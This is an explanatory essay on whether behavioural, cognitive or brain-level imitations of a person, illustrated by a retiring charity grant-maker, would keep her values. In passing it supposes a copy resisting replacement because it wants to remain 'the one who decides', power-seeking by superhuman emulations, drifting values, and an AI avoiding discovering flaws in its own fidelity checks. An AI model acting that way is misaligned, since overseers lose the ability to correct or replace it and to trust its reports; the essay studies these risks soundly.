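# How faithful a human imitation must be to preserve that person's values

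## The question, the terms and a running example

An AI system can stand in for a particular person by imitating them. Its builders can copy what the person does, how they think or how their brain works. Whether the copy keeps the person's values may depend on which of these the builders copy.

Suppose Rosa has spent ten years deciding which medical projects a charity funds. She is about to retire, and the trustees think highly of her judgement and want a copy of her to take over. One candidate is a model trained on her decisions, which reads an application and gives the answer Rosa would probably have given. Another is a model of her reasoning, built from interviews, her notes and her arguments with colleagues. The third is a computer emulation of her brain. Nobody can build one yet, and in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) experts give several reasons for doubting that anyone will soon,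 including the limits of brain scanning and a record of ambitious projects that fell short.

The job is about to change as well. The copy will have a budget a thousand times larger than Rosa's, and applicants will use AI to write applications that please it. Rosa never dealt with either. The trustees can use her old files to check whether a copy agrees with her about the old job, but they need to know whether it would still value what she values in the new one. They fear that it would spend a vast sum on things she would have found appalling. A few wrong decisions on borderline grants would not trouble them much, since Rosa made mistakes too.

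### Copying decisions

Engineers describe a decision-maker by its policy. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) defines a policy as a function that maps each situation to probabilities over actions. It is written π(a | s), the probability of action a in situation s, and the probabilities in each situation add up to one. Rosa might have a 0.7 chance of funding a certain malaria trial, a 0.2 chance of asking for more data and a 0.1 chance of saying no, but the files record only what she did. The definition uses probabilities because people are not perfectly consistent, and a tired Rosa may turn down on Friday what she would have approved on Monday.

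Behaviour cloning means training a model to predict a person's recorded actions from the situations that person faced. The model contains a large set of adjustable numbers, θ. For each recorded decision, the training procedure computes a penalty, −ln π(a | s, θ), where π(a | s, θ) is the probability the model gave to Rosa's action a in situation s. The penalty is smaller when that probability is higher. If Rosa funded the malaria trial, the penalty is about 0.1 if the model gave that choice a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if it gave 0.1. The procedure then adjusts θ slightly to reduce the average penalty, and repeats this until the model's probabilities closely match her recorded choices.

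That average covers only the situations in the record. Two models can score equally well on Rosa's ten years and still disagree completely about a grant bigger than any she made, because the average includes no such grant. The general problem is called distribution shift, which is a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those in which it is later used.

Some of the shift will come from the copy's own decisions. Santana describes how a small departure from the expert can lead a learner into situations that the expert rarely or never visited, where the learner has few or no examples to imitate and departs further. Suppose Rosa's copy favours diagnostic devices slightly more than she would. Applicants notice and propose more devices the next year. After three years the charity has a collection of projects unlike any that Rosa managed, and the copy has to decide what to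 add.

The AI-written applications are a more dangerous shift than the larger budget, which changes the job without targeting the copy's errors. An applicant's AI can try thousands of drafts, and if the copy approves some type of application that Rosa would have refused, whoever finds that type can make money from it. The new applications will therefore tend to concentrate where the copy matches her worst, and a test on ordinary applications would give little warning of this.

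### Simulation and emulation

A model of Rosa's decisions is meant to reproduce her outputs, while the other two copies are meant to reproduce some of what goes on inside her. The usual reference for this distinction is *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical report from Oxford by Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), which takes its terms from computer science. A simulation mimics outward results, while an emulation also mimics the internal causal dynamics "at some suitable level of description". The report also defines an emulation as a one-to-one model that has all the relevant properties of the original, and a simulation as a model that has only some of them.

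They give a stricter version in symbols. Let x(t) be the state of the original at time t, which for Rosa means everything in her head that affects what she does next. Given an input I, such as an application, a phone call or a bad night, one rule gives the next state, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)). Another gives the visible output, O(t) = g(x(t)). The copy has its own state X and rules F and G. It simulates Rosa if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same inputs, it gives the same outputs to within some tolerance. It emulates her if F is also the same as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. For Rosa, f includes how a visit to a failing clinic changes her view of next year's applications. A simulation can produce her decision letters without containing anything that corresponds to that change.

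Taken literally, the strict version would probably rule out emulating brains. In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state grow until the two histories have nothing in common, and Sandberg and Bostrom point out that even three neurons can behave chaotically. They settle for a weaker standard, under which an emulation may diverge from the original as long as it stays within the range expected of the original under the same noise. This fits the idea of a policy rather well, since the trustees would then ask for a copy that gives each answer with the same probability as Rosa, without requiring her exact answer every time.

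What counts as "relevant" is a crucial issue, according to Sandberg and Bostrom. A program that emulates an old computer reproduces the contents of its memory and how its processor handled them, but not the electronics. Nobody knows whether a brain emulation could stop at networks of neurons or would have to include the chemistry inside them, or something lower still. Some of what matters may also lie outside the brain. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) treats it as an open question whether a faithful emulation needs a body and, if it does, whether a generic one would be enough or it would have to closely match the original's.

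The definition does not mention neurons, so a model of Rosa's reasoning could count as an emulation at a coarser level, provided that it follows the same steps she does and those steps produce its decisions. If it reaches a decision some other way and then writes out reasons in her style, it is a simulation of Rosa explaining herself. The two could be hard to tell apart from the outside. In common use, though, "emulation" refers to emulating a brain, and Sandberg and Bostrom use *person emulation* to mean an emulation of one particular mind.

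### Grain, accuracy and coverage

"Faithful" can refer to a copy's grain, accuracy or coverage. Grain is the level at which the builders copy the original (behavioural, cognitive or neural). Accuracy is how closely the copy matches the original at that level. Coverage is the range of situations in which the copy has been trained or tested.

Suppose the model of Rosa's decisions agrees with her on 98% of the old applications that its builders held back for testing. Its grain is coarse and its accuracy is excellent, but its coverage stops at the largest budget she ever had. The builders could ask Rosa to decide several hundred made-up cases, some involving enormous sums and some written by an AI to flatter her, and train the model on her answers. Agreement might drop to 90% over this wider range, but the trustees might still reasonably prefer the retrained model for its wider coverage.

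An emulation can go wrong in the opposite way. A scan might capture every neuron but get the strength of many connections slightly wrong, producing a very fine-grained emulation that is short-tempered and muddles the names of drugs. Or the emulation might pass every check, when the checks consisted only of an hour's quiet conversation. The model of her reasoning may weigh cost against lives saved just as she does, but omit her reason for once walking away from a project that met all her criteria, because nobody asked her about it.

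Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, report an experiment in which robots learned to handle a cabinet in simulation before trying a real one. After training on an exact digital replica of the real scene, the robot succeeded every time in simulation but 25% of the time in reality. Stronger random variation during training raised the real success rate to 55%, and training on "digital cousins", scenes with similar but not identical furniture, raised it to 90%. These numbers do not carry over to Rosa, because the copy was of a room and not of a person, but they show that a perfect match to one situation can be less useful than a rough match to many. Gao and colleagues add that covering many situations is not enough if the simulated physics of contact is inadequate. They also say that in behaviour cloning, a low error on the demonstrations does not guarantee success in use, which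 depends on whether the demonstrations cover the situations that come up.

Grain matters so much to the argument because no one can test a copy of Rosa on everything in advance, and a fine enough grain might bring coverage with it. A model of her decisions has only the regularities in her record to work from, while a working emulation would have whatever produced the record. The online essay *Alignment as uploading with more steps* gives this as the reason to expect a brain simulation to carry over to unfamiliar tasks, since the same brain does the new task as did the old ones. For that step the essay sets aside the fact that brains keep learning, which is a large omission over a career.

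### Why the question matters for AI

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act on the values of the people they serve. A basic worry is that a system much more capable than its makers might not share their values at all. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* calls emulation an existence proof to the contrary. If a person's brain is scanned and the emulation runs faster than the original, the result is a more capable agent that may care about the same things. The essay distinguishes the weak claim that a typical emulation would care at least a little about its original from the strong claim that a near-perfect match of values is possible. It holds the strong claim to be roughly true of some people and not of others. The claims are also conditional, since an emulation that its original forced to work without reward might turn against that person, and one left to itself would tend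 to drift away over time.

So far this argument is only about what could exist, and it is reassuring only to the extent that the person being copied has good values. One reader objected in the comments under the essay that some people are so badly disposed towards others that even a flawless copy of them would be dangerous. If Rosa favours her old university, a faithful copy of her will favour it too, while controlling a thousand times as much money.

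The question already arises for language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, because they begin as imitators. They are first trained to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, most of it written by people. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that this teaches the models to simulate many characters, real and fictional, and that further training (post-training) refines one of them, the helpful Assistant that users meet. They are unsure how complete this account is, and in particular whether anything besides the Assistant has aims of its own.

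The further training measurably affects the imitation. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, gathered the responses of 208,021 participants in psychological experiments and checked how well different models predicted them. Models with only the first stage of training predicted these responses better than their further-trained versions in almost every comparison. The average gap was small, about 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions, but within one family of models it grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over successive generations. Further training does not always have this effect. Centaur, a model further trained on human experimental data, predicted people better than the model it started from, even on tasks it had not seen. The study measured choices in experiments, which are quite different from values. Still,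 giving a model a participant's age, education, questionnaire answers and similar details made almost no difference to how well it predicted that individual, a result that bears directly on Rosa.

Developers try to keep a model near its imitative starting point. Much of the later training is reinforcement learning, in which the system learns from rewards, and a standard precaution is to penalise the new policy for departing from the old one. The size of the penalty depends on the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) showed in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* that this penalty can fail to keep the system's behaviour similar to that of the trusted policy.

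### The main answers

Cohen and Hutter (2025) give the most optimistic answer in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They argue that an advanced imitator of humans would probably not cause human extinction, which is a narrower claim than saying it would keep Rosa's values. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) makes a more modest case for imitation, that even a perfect imitator performs only as well as the person it imitates but might still help find better methods as a research assistant.

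Researchers who train robots by demonstration tend to treat the problem as one of coverage, and one of their remedies is to repeatedly ask the expert what to do in situations the learner has encountered. Another approach has the AI imitate its overseers, or act in ways they would approve of, so it must get their judgement of its actions right. Those who think the cognitive level is enough would copy how Rosa reasons and learns without copying her neurons.

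Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, warns that predicting a person is harder than being one, so a very accurate imitator might contain something more capable than Rosa, with different goals. According to *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, it is very difficult to build a smarter agent that shares a typical person's values unless it is built around an emulation of that person, and it may be impossible to do so perfectly. One of the essay's readers doubted that even an emulation would be enough, because people's values change over ten years and a copy that runs faster than the original would live through those years sooner.

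## What it means for a copy to keep a person's values

Rosa's trustees want a copy that still values what she values, and they could judge it by at least three standards. The *same-choice standard* requires the copy to choose as Rosa would in the same situation. The *endorsement standard* requires it to choose what Rosa would approve of if someone described the situation to her today. The *reflection standard* requires it to reach the conclusions Rosa would reach after careful thought, with good information and plenty of time.

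On an ordinary grant, a copy could easily meet all three standards. But when a situation affects the judgement of the person in it, a copy can meet one standard and fail another. Suppose an applicant's AI writes a letter so moving that Rosa, reading it alone, would fund a useless clinic. A copy that falls for the same letter meets the same-choice standard but fails the endorsement standard, because Rosa would be horrified to hear today that such a letter might work on her.

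Tiredness and low spirits can have the same effect. In his part of *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), a symposium with Lewis and Johnston, Michael Smith quotes the philosopher Michael Stocker on how illness, apathy and despair can leave people able to see all the good they could do but without the will to do it. Smith concludes that someone who judges an action desirable will have some motive to do it unless they are irrational, and he counts such conditions as a source of irrationality. A copy that perfectly matched Rosa on Friday afternoons would reproduce these states.

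The endorsement and reflection standards differ when Rosa would change her mind. Suppose she has always refused to fund work on mental illness because she doubts anyone can measure the results, but a month of reading the recent trials would persuade her otherwise. Today she would endorse a copy that refuses such projects, but after that month she would want it to fund them. The two standards are likely to differ widely in the new job, because Rosa has no settled opinion about most of what a thousandfold budget could buy and might make up an answer on the spot if the trustees asked her.

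The reflection standard resembles the theory in Lewis (1999), *Dispositional theories of value*, that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. Lewis lists questions that this definition leaves open, including which conditions are ideal and who "we" are. Both questions are a problem for the trustees. Rosa might reach different conclusions after a month of reading with an economist than after a month of visiting hospices, and neither is obviously the wrong way to reflect. Cole Wyeth, who wrote *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, doubts that even one person's values always converge, and guesses that whether they do depends on the environment.

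### What valuing involves

The standard the trustees should use depends partly on what it means to value something. On the simplest account, to value something is to be disposed to choose it and to react to it in characteristic ways. A behavioural copy could then have Rosa's values, provided it reproduced all of these dispositions. A separate difficulty is that its builders would have to infer them from a limited record of her choices.

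Another account identifies valuing with wanting to have a desire. Suppose Rosa wishes she didn't feel a pull towards projects from her old university. The record shows only the extra grants to the university, so a model of her decisions would not capture the wish. To keep her values in this sense, a copy would need the pull, the wish to be rid of it and some process by which the wish occasionally overrides the pull, so it would have to imitate her at least at the cognitive level.

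Other philosophers think valuing involves more than either of these. Samuel Scheffler distinguishes valuing something from wanting it and from wanting to want it. Svavarsdóttir (2020), in *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value*, treats valuing as an attitude that stably underlies a person's motives, emotions and deliberation across time and circumstances. Na'aman (2015), in *Loving, Valuing, Regretting, and Being Oneself*, holds that attachments to people and projects help determine who someone is, and that regret over what happens to those people and projects shows to what extent. If Rosa values rural clinics in this way, she is miserable when one closes, notices a falling vaccination rate in a footnote, and treats it as a reason to act. A copy would need something that functions as her emotions do, as well as her reasoning. Nobody knows whether this requires a neural copy or whether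 something much coarser than a brain could do it.

Stability also matters. If a copy stopped giving weight to rural clinics as soon as its budget grew, then on Svavarsdóttir's account there would be reason to doubt that the copy had ever valued them, however well it had done on Rosa's old files.

### A machine that behaves like a person without thinking

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that separates behaviour from thought about as sharply as possible. Its programmers write down every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side always replies sensibly. To make the replies convincing, they imagine how a particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, would answer. When someone types a sentence, the machine randomly picks a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. After the person answers, it does the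 same with the conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on. Block thinks the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking before the conversation began.

Nobody could build this machine by ordinary means. Block uses a rough figure of 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful twenty-word sentences. If an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them, there are (10<sup>15</sup>)<sup>100</sup> = 10<sup>1500</sup> possible conversations, more than there are particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, since he is attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence. He also argues that a person can take in only finitely many distinguishable sights and sounds in a given time, so a similar table could in principle run a robot that did everything a person does. Hanoch Ben-Yami disputes Block's conclusion in *Behaviorism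 and psychologism*, arguing that whether the machine is intelligent depends on its linguistic behaviour, not the process behind it.

Block's machine was meant to test accounts of intelligence, but it works equally well as a test of accounts of valuing. Imagine a table that lists what Rosa would choose in every situation that could arise in her new job. If valuing is a disposition to choose, the table has her values, which many people would take as a reason to reject that account. On the other accounts, the table has no values, because it has no desires about its desires and does not care whether a clinic closes. Yet it would still protect what Rosa valued, because it would send every pound where she would have sent it.

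The trustees might well be satisfied with that. The programmers could even fill the table with the choices Rosa would endorse, or with those she would make after long reflection, so a machine with no values of its own could meet any of the three standards. But it can only give answers that are already in its table. Block considers the objection that his machine couldn't reply sensibly to a question about the latest news. He answers that it could imitate an intelligent Robinson Crusoe who has missed the last 25 years, or that the programmers could update it from time to time. The first option doesn't suit a charity, which has to respond to new events. The second requires the programmers to know already what Rosa would do about a new disease, for example, which is what the trustees wanted to learn from the copy.

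So the trustees have a practical reason to want a copy that really cares about the clinics, even if they have no interest in its inner life. Caring would give it some basis for decisions that nobody had worked out in advance. Other bases might also work. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that AIs with alien motivations might be reliable enough for real use, even in situations outside their training, but that it is still extremely dangerous to depend on such motivations to keep AIs smarter than people from seeking power. Whether the copy really cares may also matter to Rosa for its own sake, if she hopes it will continue her and not just her policy.

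Block also imagines machines that simulate a person by computing the successive states of their psychological mechanisms, their neurons or even their elementary particles. Such a machine could handle new situations, and one that could simulate an hour might simulate ten years by solving the same equations repeatedly. He calls these machines "arguably" unintelligent, because working out what Rosa's thinking would produce is not the same as thinking. He admits that the case is incomplete. In a note, he allows that some symbol-manipulating systems do think, but says that the one he describes doesn't, because the causal relations among its states fail to mirror those among a person's mental states. An emulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's strict sense would mirror those relations by definition, so the objection applies much less to it than to a machine that only reasons about descriptions of Rosa.

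### An exact copy in an unfamiliar position

Suppose the copy is an emulation of Rosa's brain, correct in every detail that matters, so it meets the same-choice standard by construction. Its situation still differs from hers because it is a copy. If it runs a thousand times faster than she does, it lives through nearly three years for each of the trustees' days. It may work alone, or with a hundred duplicates who share its blind spots and so tend to agree with it, and ministers want its attention. Rosa has never lived like this, and if she had, she might have become someone whose decisions she would reject today. The copy would then do exactly what she would have done in its situation, but fail the endorsement standard. If the isolation or flattery had also damaged its thinking, it would fail the reflection standard too.

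Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, describe a fictional emulation called Emma, whom a company builds from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Her developers make her goals stable in a wide range of mundane circumstances. When they expose her to social exclusion, betrayal and bereavement, her goals slip until they alter her again. Her performance also collapses if she runs for more than a hundred subjective years without a reset. Bradley and Saad invented Emma to examine how people might mistreat such a mind, and she is a composite rather than a copy of one person, so her story is not evidence of what an emulation of Rosa would do. It does suggest that the trustees should test whether the emulation's goals survive such experiences and whether it still performs well after a long run without a reset.

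Wyeth accepts that an emulation could go insane if it ran 10,000 times faster than everything around it, but he expects competent builders to avoid this. Slow drift worries him more, and he suspects that near-perfect agreement between original and emulation would usually break down eventually. When a reader objected that people's values shift over a decade, he answered that people usually endorse the way their own values have changed. One reply was that this endorsement is about 70% tautology, since people prefer the values they now hold, 20% rationalisation, and only 10% real agreement, meaning that the earlier self would have approved of the change if asked in advance. The percentages are guesses, but the endorsement standard does depend on whether the earlier self would approve. Wyeth is confident that his own earlier self would approve of him. A Rosa who had lived for a thousand years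 would be a much harder case, and neither side has any evidence about one.

### Are people themselves safe?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, generalised this worry in two December 2018 posts that now appear under *Human-AI Safety* on the forum LessWrong. Machine-learning systems often fail under distribution shift, especially on inputs designed to fool them. Human judgement also developed in a limited range of situations, so Dai sees no reason to expect it to avoid the same fault. Advanced AI will take people outside that range. It could give them power faster than their moral development can keep up, offer them pleasures they cannot resist, or produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. Some of this would be deliberate, and the attacker would have an advantage, because it is easier to check whether a target has changed their mind than to tell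 manipulation apart from useful information.

If Dai is right, a faithful copy of Rosa inherits the fault. He raised this concern in *Just Imitate Humans?*, which discusses Michael Cohen's suggestion that many fast imitations of people might stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. A wiki page titled *Human safety problem* collects similar remarks, including one that human friendliness is largely a means of cooperating with people of similar power, and often breaks down when someone gains much more power. Rosa has been kind to applicants for ten years, but during that time she had trustees above her and colleagues who could complain.

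Dai's argument requires only that Rosa's choices can depart from what she would endorse today or would conclude on reflection, and they can under two of the three standards. The third, the same-choice standard, leaves no room for her to be mistaken about her own values, which gives force to the objection that the argument makes no sense. A vision system errs when it calls a turtle a rifle because there is a fact about what the picture shows, but if Rosa's values are simply hers, it is unclear what she could be getting wrong when power changes them.

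Others point out that people can slow down and reason explicitly when a situation feels strange, and that such reasoning has worked fairly well in a world very unlike the one humans evolved in. Dai agrees that gut feeling and reasoning check each other, but he thinks they can also fail in the same direction. He cites cults and conspiracy theories as cases where people have already exploited this. A more capable persuader would presumably exploit it more effectively.

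Cohen replies in *Just Imitate Humans?* that a model would have to make an extreme mistake to conclude that people are completely indifferent to human life, and he does not think small or moderate errors about values would end the world. He adds that operators could keep control by giving the imitations incentives and tasks that people can do, since an imitation would have to be very unlike a person to organise a rebellion against everyone's interests. He also proposes imitating contented people who earnestly try to follow instructions, and freezing the imitation once it is good enough. This is a reasonable answer to the fear of a slightly inaccurate copy doing ordinary work, but a weaker answer to Dai, who worries about accurate copies under extraordinary pressure. Rosa's copy would be under a good deal of pressure in the new job.

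Dai suggests changing the copy's surroundings. An emulated person could live in a familiar and supportive virtual environment, with company, and the AI that acts in the world would aim at whatever such people would conclude. The same-choice and reflection standards would then agree. This setup would take an enormous amount of computing, so Dai would have the AI learn from ordinary people in the meantime. One reader at first preferred to trust people who are actually in a difficult situation over people who judge it from a comfortable distance. The reader dropped this objection when another pointed out that the emulated people could choose to have any experience they thought would improve their judgement.

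### Values that refer to the self

Even without any pressure, an exact copy may want something different from the original, because some values refer to the person who holds them. Let U(o, i) be how good an outcome o is from the standpoint of person i. Rosa ranks outcomes by U(o, Rosa). Her copy has inherited the same function but ranks them by U(o, copy). The two rankings agree for a value such as "fewer children die of malaria". They differ for "I want to solve it myself", because Rosa wants to be the one who solves the problem and her copy wants the copy to solve it.

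"My children" is somewhere in between. The copy remembers bringing up Rosa's two sons and loves them. If Rosa wants her sons to do well, the copy wants that too, and the boys have one more person to help them. If she also values being their mother, with a mother's place at their weddings, then she and the copy want a place that only one of them can have.

Wyeth, for example, wants to solve maths problems for the next ten thousand years, and it would not be enough for him that somebody solved them. He thinks such self-referential values come naturally to any mind of limited capacity, because it has to reason about its own mistakes ("I am wrong in this specific way") and so builds its picture of the world partly around itself. He takes this as support for copying people, since an unrelated AI that proved the theorems for him would not give him what he wants. An emulation could, but only if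 he accepted its work as his own. Wyeth calls this re-centring a person's values on the emulation, and says that it can fail for people whose values depend heavily on being who and where they are.

The problem could come up even in grant-making. Rosa likes being the person who decides. This is harmless in her, and she is retiring anyway. Her copy need never retire, and when the trustees want to replace it, the "I" in "I should be the one who decides" will refer to the copy, even though Rosa would probably tell it to step down if she were asked today.

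### Wyeth's claims about emulations

Wyeth claims that a typical emulation would care at least a little about its original, even in extreme cases. If an emulation of a randomly chosen, psychologically normal person gained control of everything, he expects it would protect the original and try to improve her life. If its own improved successors later harmed her, that would be an accident. Near-perfect agreement is not guaranteed, since no law of nature forces people to cooperate with their emulations.

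Wyeth is more inclined to believe that emulation is necessary. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an AI watches a person, infers what they want and acts on its best guess. Wyeth predicts that if this ever works over a wide enough range of tasks, it will be because the AI's model of the person has become a full emulation. The emulation could omit details such as how the person bends their wrist when flossing, but not much that affects their preferences. He has no proof, and would like to see a theorem showing that an agent aligned with a person must contain a model of that person. He also proposes a way to train such a model from behaviour and brain recordings.

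The obvious counterexamples are people who care about each other without being copies. Wyeth discusses altruists, parents and friends:

- Most altruists care more about themselves than about those they help. A truly selfless altruist might be roughly aligned with other selfless altruists, and Wyeth accepts this as a possible counterexample, though he suspects that each of them would build a slightly different ideal world.
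- Parents, he thinks, are not really aligned with their children. They instil their own values, and children want their parents' approval, which makes the two look closer than they are. Parents do care about their children, with the help of very detailed mental models of them.
- He believes that the closeness of a friendship is essentially the detail in which each friend can simulate the other, so he counts friendship as evidence for his view.

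The last two answers use "emulation" very loosely. A mother's model of her son is more detailed than a stranger's, but it is nothing like a one-to-one model of his mind, and she is often wrong about what he wants. If a model that rough is enough for reliable care, something far short of an emulation might be enough for an AI. Wyeth could point out that parental care is not full alignment, but the trustees are not asking for full alignment.

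Dai objects that people's preferences are often vague or inconsistent, and that there may be facts about how to make them well-defined. If so, an AI that knew those facts could serve Rosa without emulating her, while an emulation of Rosa might never do the necessary philosophy because it lacked the ability or interest. The emulation would then meet the same-choice standard but never the reflection standard. Wyeth replies that a person's values may be about as complex as the person's mind, so that working them out exactly requires running the mind. He adds that his plan needs only some of the emulations to work out their values.

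### One person's values and everyone's

Wyeth does not believe that "human values" exist for an AI to have, and recommends only aligning one agent with one person. Roger Dearnaley, in *3. Uploading*, also thinks that people differ, but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He mainly argues that someone can have human desires, as Stalin did, without being aligned with other people's. Most people have a conscience and some sense of fairness, but they also want security, admiration and advantages for their families. Dearnaley thinks they are generally less misaligned than an AI with no interest in humans would be, but still a long way from well aligned. He concludes that nobody's emulation should be trusted with superhuman abilities, and that society would need well-aligned AI to keep emulations in check. Wyeth would emulate more than ten people, and eventually perhaps everyone, and let the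 decent ones enforce norms on the rest as they do now. Dearnaley worries that under such a plan emulations could improve themselves at different speeds, and the others would be unable to restrain whoever got furthest ahead.

For the trustees, this means that keeping Rosa's values and keeping the values most people share are separate requirements. Nearly everything that would appal Rosa, such as a drug trial on children without their parents' consent, would appal almost anyone. A copy could lose everything distinctive about her and still refuse to fund such a trial. Her particular values matter more in close decisions, such as whether to reach a remote district at three times the usual cost per patient, and the trustees have said they can accept some mistakes there. But most people also like status and are reluctant to give up power, and Rosa's copy would share those traits however accurately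 it reproduced her views on clinics.

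## How closeness between a person and a copy can be measured

Whichever standard the trustees choose, they need a way to measure how close a copy is to Rosa. The strictest measure would require an emulation to match her brain neuron by neuron and moment by moment. Her own brain would almost certainly fail that test if someone could rewind it and run it again.

Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, did something similar with a computer model of a small piece of rat cortex. The model has 31,346 neurons and about 36 million synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. Real synapses often release no transmitter when a signal arrives, so the model includes such chance events. They saved the model's complete state and ran it twice from that state with different chance events. Within 20 milliseconds, the neurons' voltages in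 the two runs differed more than half as much as in unrelated runs. They also compared two runs with the same chance events, except that one neuron in one run fired one extra time. These runs separated more slowly but ended up about as far apart, so the network is chaotic as well as noisy.

Yet when the same network received weak signals from the thalamus, which relays information from the senses, it could respond with spikes whose timing was reliable to the millisecond. The detailed activity in Rosa's brain never repeats exactly, but she still recognises her sons every time.

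Sandberg and Bostrom suggest testing whether an emulation meets their weaker standard by checking that the errors in the model and its parameters are smaller than the brain's own noise. A computer has to round off the quantities it stores, but each extra bit halves the rounding error, so engineers can make this error smaller than the noise from heat or unreliable synapses. They can also replace the noise with the output of a random number generator, unless the noise conceals something the brain uses. Sandberg and Bostrom know of no evidence that it does.

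The test assumes scale separation, which means that large-scale behaviour does not depend on the details of smaller-scale processes. Sandberg and Bostrom mention an experiment in which stimulating individual neurons influenced a sensory decision, so some tiny disturbances affect behaviour. Presumably the brain's own noise sometimes does too, and nobody would say that Rosa had lost her values because of it.

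### Errors that point in the same direction

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Faithful simulation*, imagines asking an AI to scan someone's brain and simulate it faster than the brain itself could run. He calls the simulation adequate if using it in place of the real brain gives the same expected value to within some small amount ε. By this definition, the trustees' copy would be adequate if its grants did almost as much good as Rosa's would have done.

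An AI can apply this definition only if it already knows what people value, so Yudkowsky looks for a test of faithfulness that doesn't require such knowledge. The test would rule out a slight error in modelling serotonin that turned the person into a psychopath, and it might also rule out many changes that nobody would mind. He would accept being too strict because a stricter test may be simpler to specify. Telling the AI to preserve what the brain computes would still require it to know what people value. A brain can be regarded as computing whether its synapses have fired an odd or even number of times, and the only reason to let an emulation get this wrong is that nobody cares about it.

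He would prefer a test that the AI can apply to small parts, such as single neurons and synapses, or at most two interacting cortical columns (small groups of connected neurons). His reason is partly ethical, since an AI checking whole brains might run millions of simulated people for ten seconds each and then switch them off, which could amount to killing them.

But Yudkowsky also sees that a test of small parts could fail, because an error that might be too small to matter at one synapse could change the person if it occurred at every synapse. Suppose a brain has 10<sup>14</sup> synapses and the simulation gets each one wrong by an amount d. If the errors are random, as likely to be too high as too low, most of them cancel out. Their typical total grows with the square root of the number of synapses, so it is √(10<sup>14</sup>) × d = 10<sup>7</sup>d. If all the errors are in the same direction,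 the total is 10<sup>14</sup>d, ten million times larger. In Yudkowsky's example, every simulated synapse releases slightly too much serotonin. If each released 1% too much, the total would also be 1% too high, whereas random errors of 1% would change it by only about one part in a billion.

This is also a problem for the noise test. If the brain's noise is independent from one synapse to the next, it mostly cancels out too. A shared error a thousand times smaller than the noise at each synapse could then add up to ten thousand times the noise in the total. Someone checking synapses one at a time would need about a million measurements to notice it. This calculation treats the brain as a simple sum, but a real brain is more complicated and might correct or amplify a small shared error. Still, engineers would have to compare the model's errors with the noise in large-scale quantities as well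 as in single synapses.

Errors of this kind already occur in brain modelling. *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) describes a reconstruction of a fruit fly larva's brain in which manual checks suggested that the software had missed some connections. Every missed connection makes the network sparser, and Linssen and Koene warn that such errors in a copy of a person's brain might erase or distort memories. Another of their examples comes from simulation software, which advances time in small steps. If the steps are too long, neurons fire in unison when they shouldn't, and the effect gradually disappears as the steps get shorter.

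### Whether a judge can tell them apart

In a comment under Yudkowsky's article, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed judging the copy by its behaviour alone. A distinguisher, either a person or a machine, sees outputs from the original and the copy and tries to tell which is which. The copy is adequate if this is hard. To make "hard" more precise, Christiano suggested that the distinguisher would ideally be as competent as the system that produces the copy, and that system would try to fool it.

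Chaos doesn't prevent this test from working, because no distinguisher can do better than guess if the copy gives every answer with the same probability as Rosa. Christiano also considered letting the distinguisher see measurements of the simulated brain, but he doubted that this would help much.

The proposal depends on the distinguisher learning to detect the differences that matter. Christiano thought a powerful AI could probably do this easily if a difference was really important. Yudkowsky (2016) replied three days later that the approach was promising, though Christiano had expected him to call it far too hard to count on. Yudkowsky was encouraged by generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces outputs such as images and another tries to tell them from real ones. He also thought it quite possible that the simulated person would be faithful if a reasonably intelligent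 judge could find no difference in the behaviour of neural columns.

Yudkowsky was worried about three possible failures. An AI asked to ensure that it knows of no differences might in effect avoid finding out about them. A limited AI that tested only columns, without comparing thousands of simulated people with thousands of real brains, might miss small differences that together gave the person an 80% chance of schizophrenia. And an equally intelligent judge might always be able to tell the copy from the original, especially if the copy took enough shortcuts to run usefully fast. Faithful and unfaithful copies would then both fail, so the test couldn't tell them apart. He thought this last problem could be repaired, though perhaps not easily.

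A copy of Rosa might be distinguishable from her because it never makes a spelling mistake, but the trustees would not mind that difference. In *Selective similarity metrics for imitation*, an AI alignment researcher writing as jessicat (2016) suggests scoring an imitation more heavily on the features that people care about. One option is to match only certain statistics of the person's behaviour, such as the average and spread of the numbers they write down. Another is to add a score for those statistics to an ordinary score for predicting the person's actions.

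Matching a few statistics could go wrong. Suppose Rosa would give a project either nothing or £100,000, with equal probability. The average and standard deviation of her grant are both £50,000. If an imitation draws its grants from a bell curve with the same average and standard deviation, nearly every sum it awards is one she would never choose, and about one in six is negative. The article says it is unclear how safe such scoring is, because an AI may act dangerously wherever it does a task differently from a person. Someone also has to decide which features matter, which brings back the problem that Yudkowsky hoped to avoid.

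### When the copy cannot do what the person does

The copies discussed so far could match the original. In *Against mimicry*, Christiano considers what happens when a copy can't. He starts with an AI that predicts what its user would do and then does it. Its main attraction is that it should never do anything the user wouldn't do, so it wouldn't attempt an elaborate scheme to take over the world unless the user was already inclined to.

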